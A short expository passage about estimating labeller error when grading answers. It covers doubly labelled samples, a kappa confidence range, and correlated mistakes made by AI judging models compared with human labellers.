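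The developer also needs a second label on some answers to estimate how often the labeller is wrong. Valjakka and colleagues had one person label all 900 answers and a second person label 300 of them. This gave a 95% range of 0.73 to 0.88 for kappa, enough to show that the labels were reasonably reliable but not to estimate the error rate precisely. The doubly labelled sample should include some answers that the first labeller marked correct, because rechecking only those marked wrong cannot reveal the errors that the first labeller missed.

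All these calculations assume that the second labeller makes different mistakes from the first. A judging model asked twice will often repeat its mistake, and two judges given the same strict prompt may reject the same correct answers. It makes sense to use a judging model for the thousands of training labels and people for the few hundred used in recalibration and testing.
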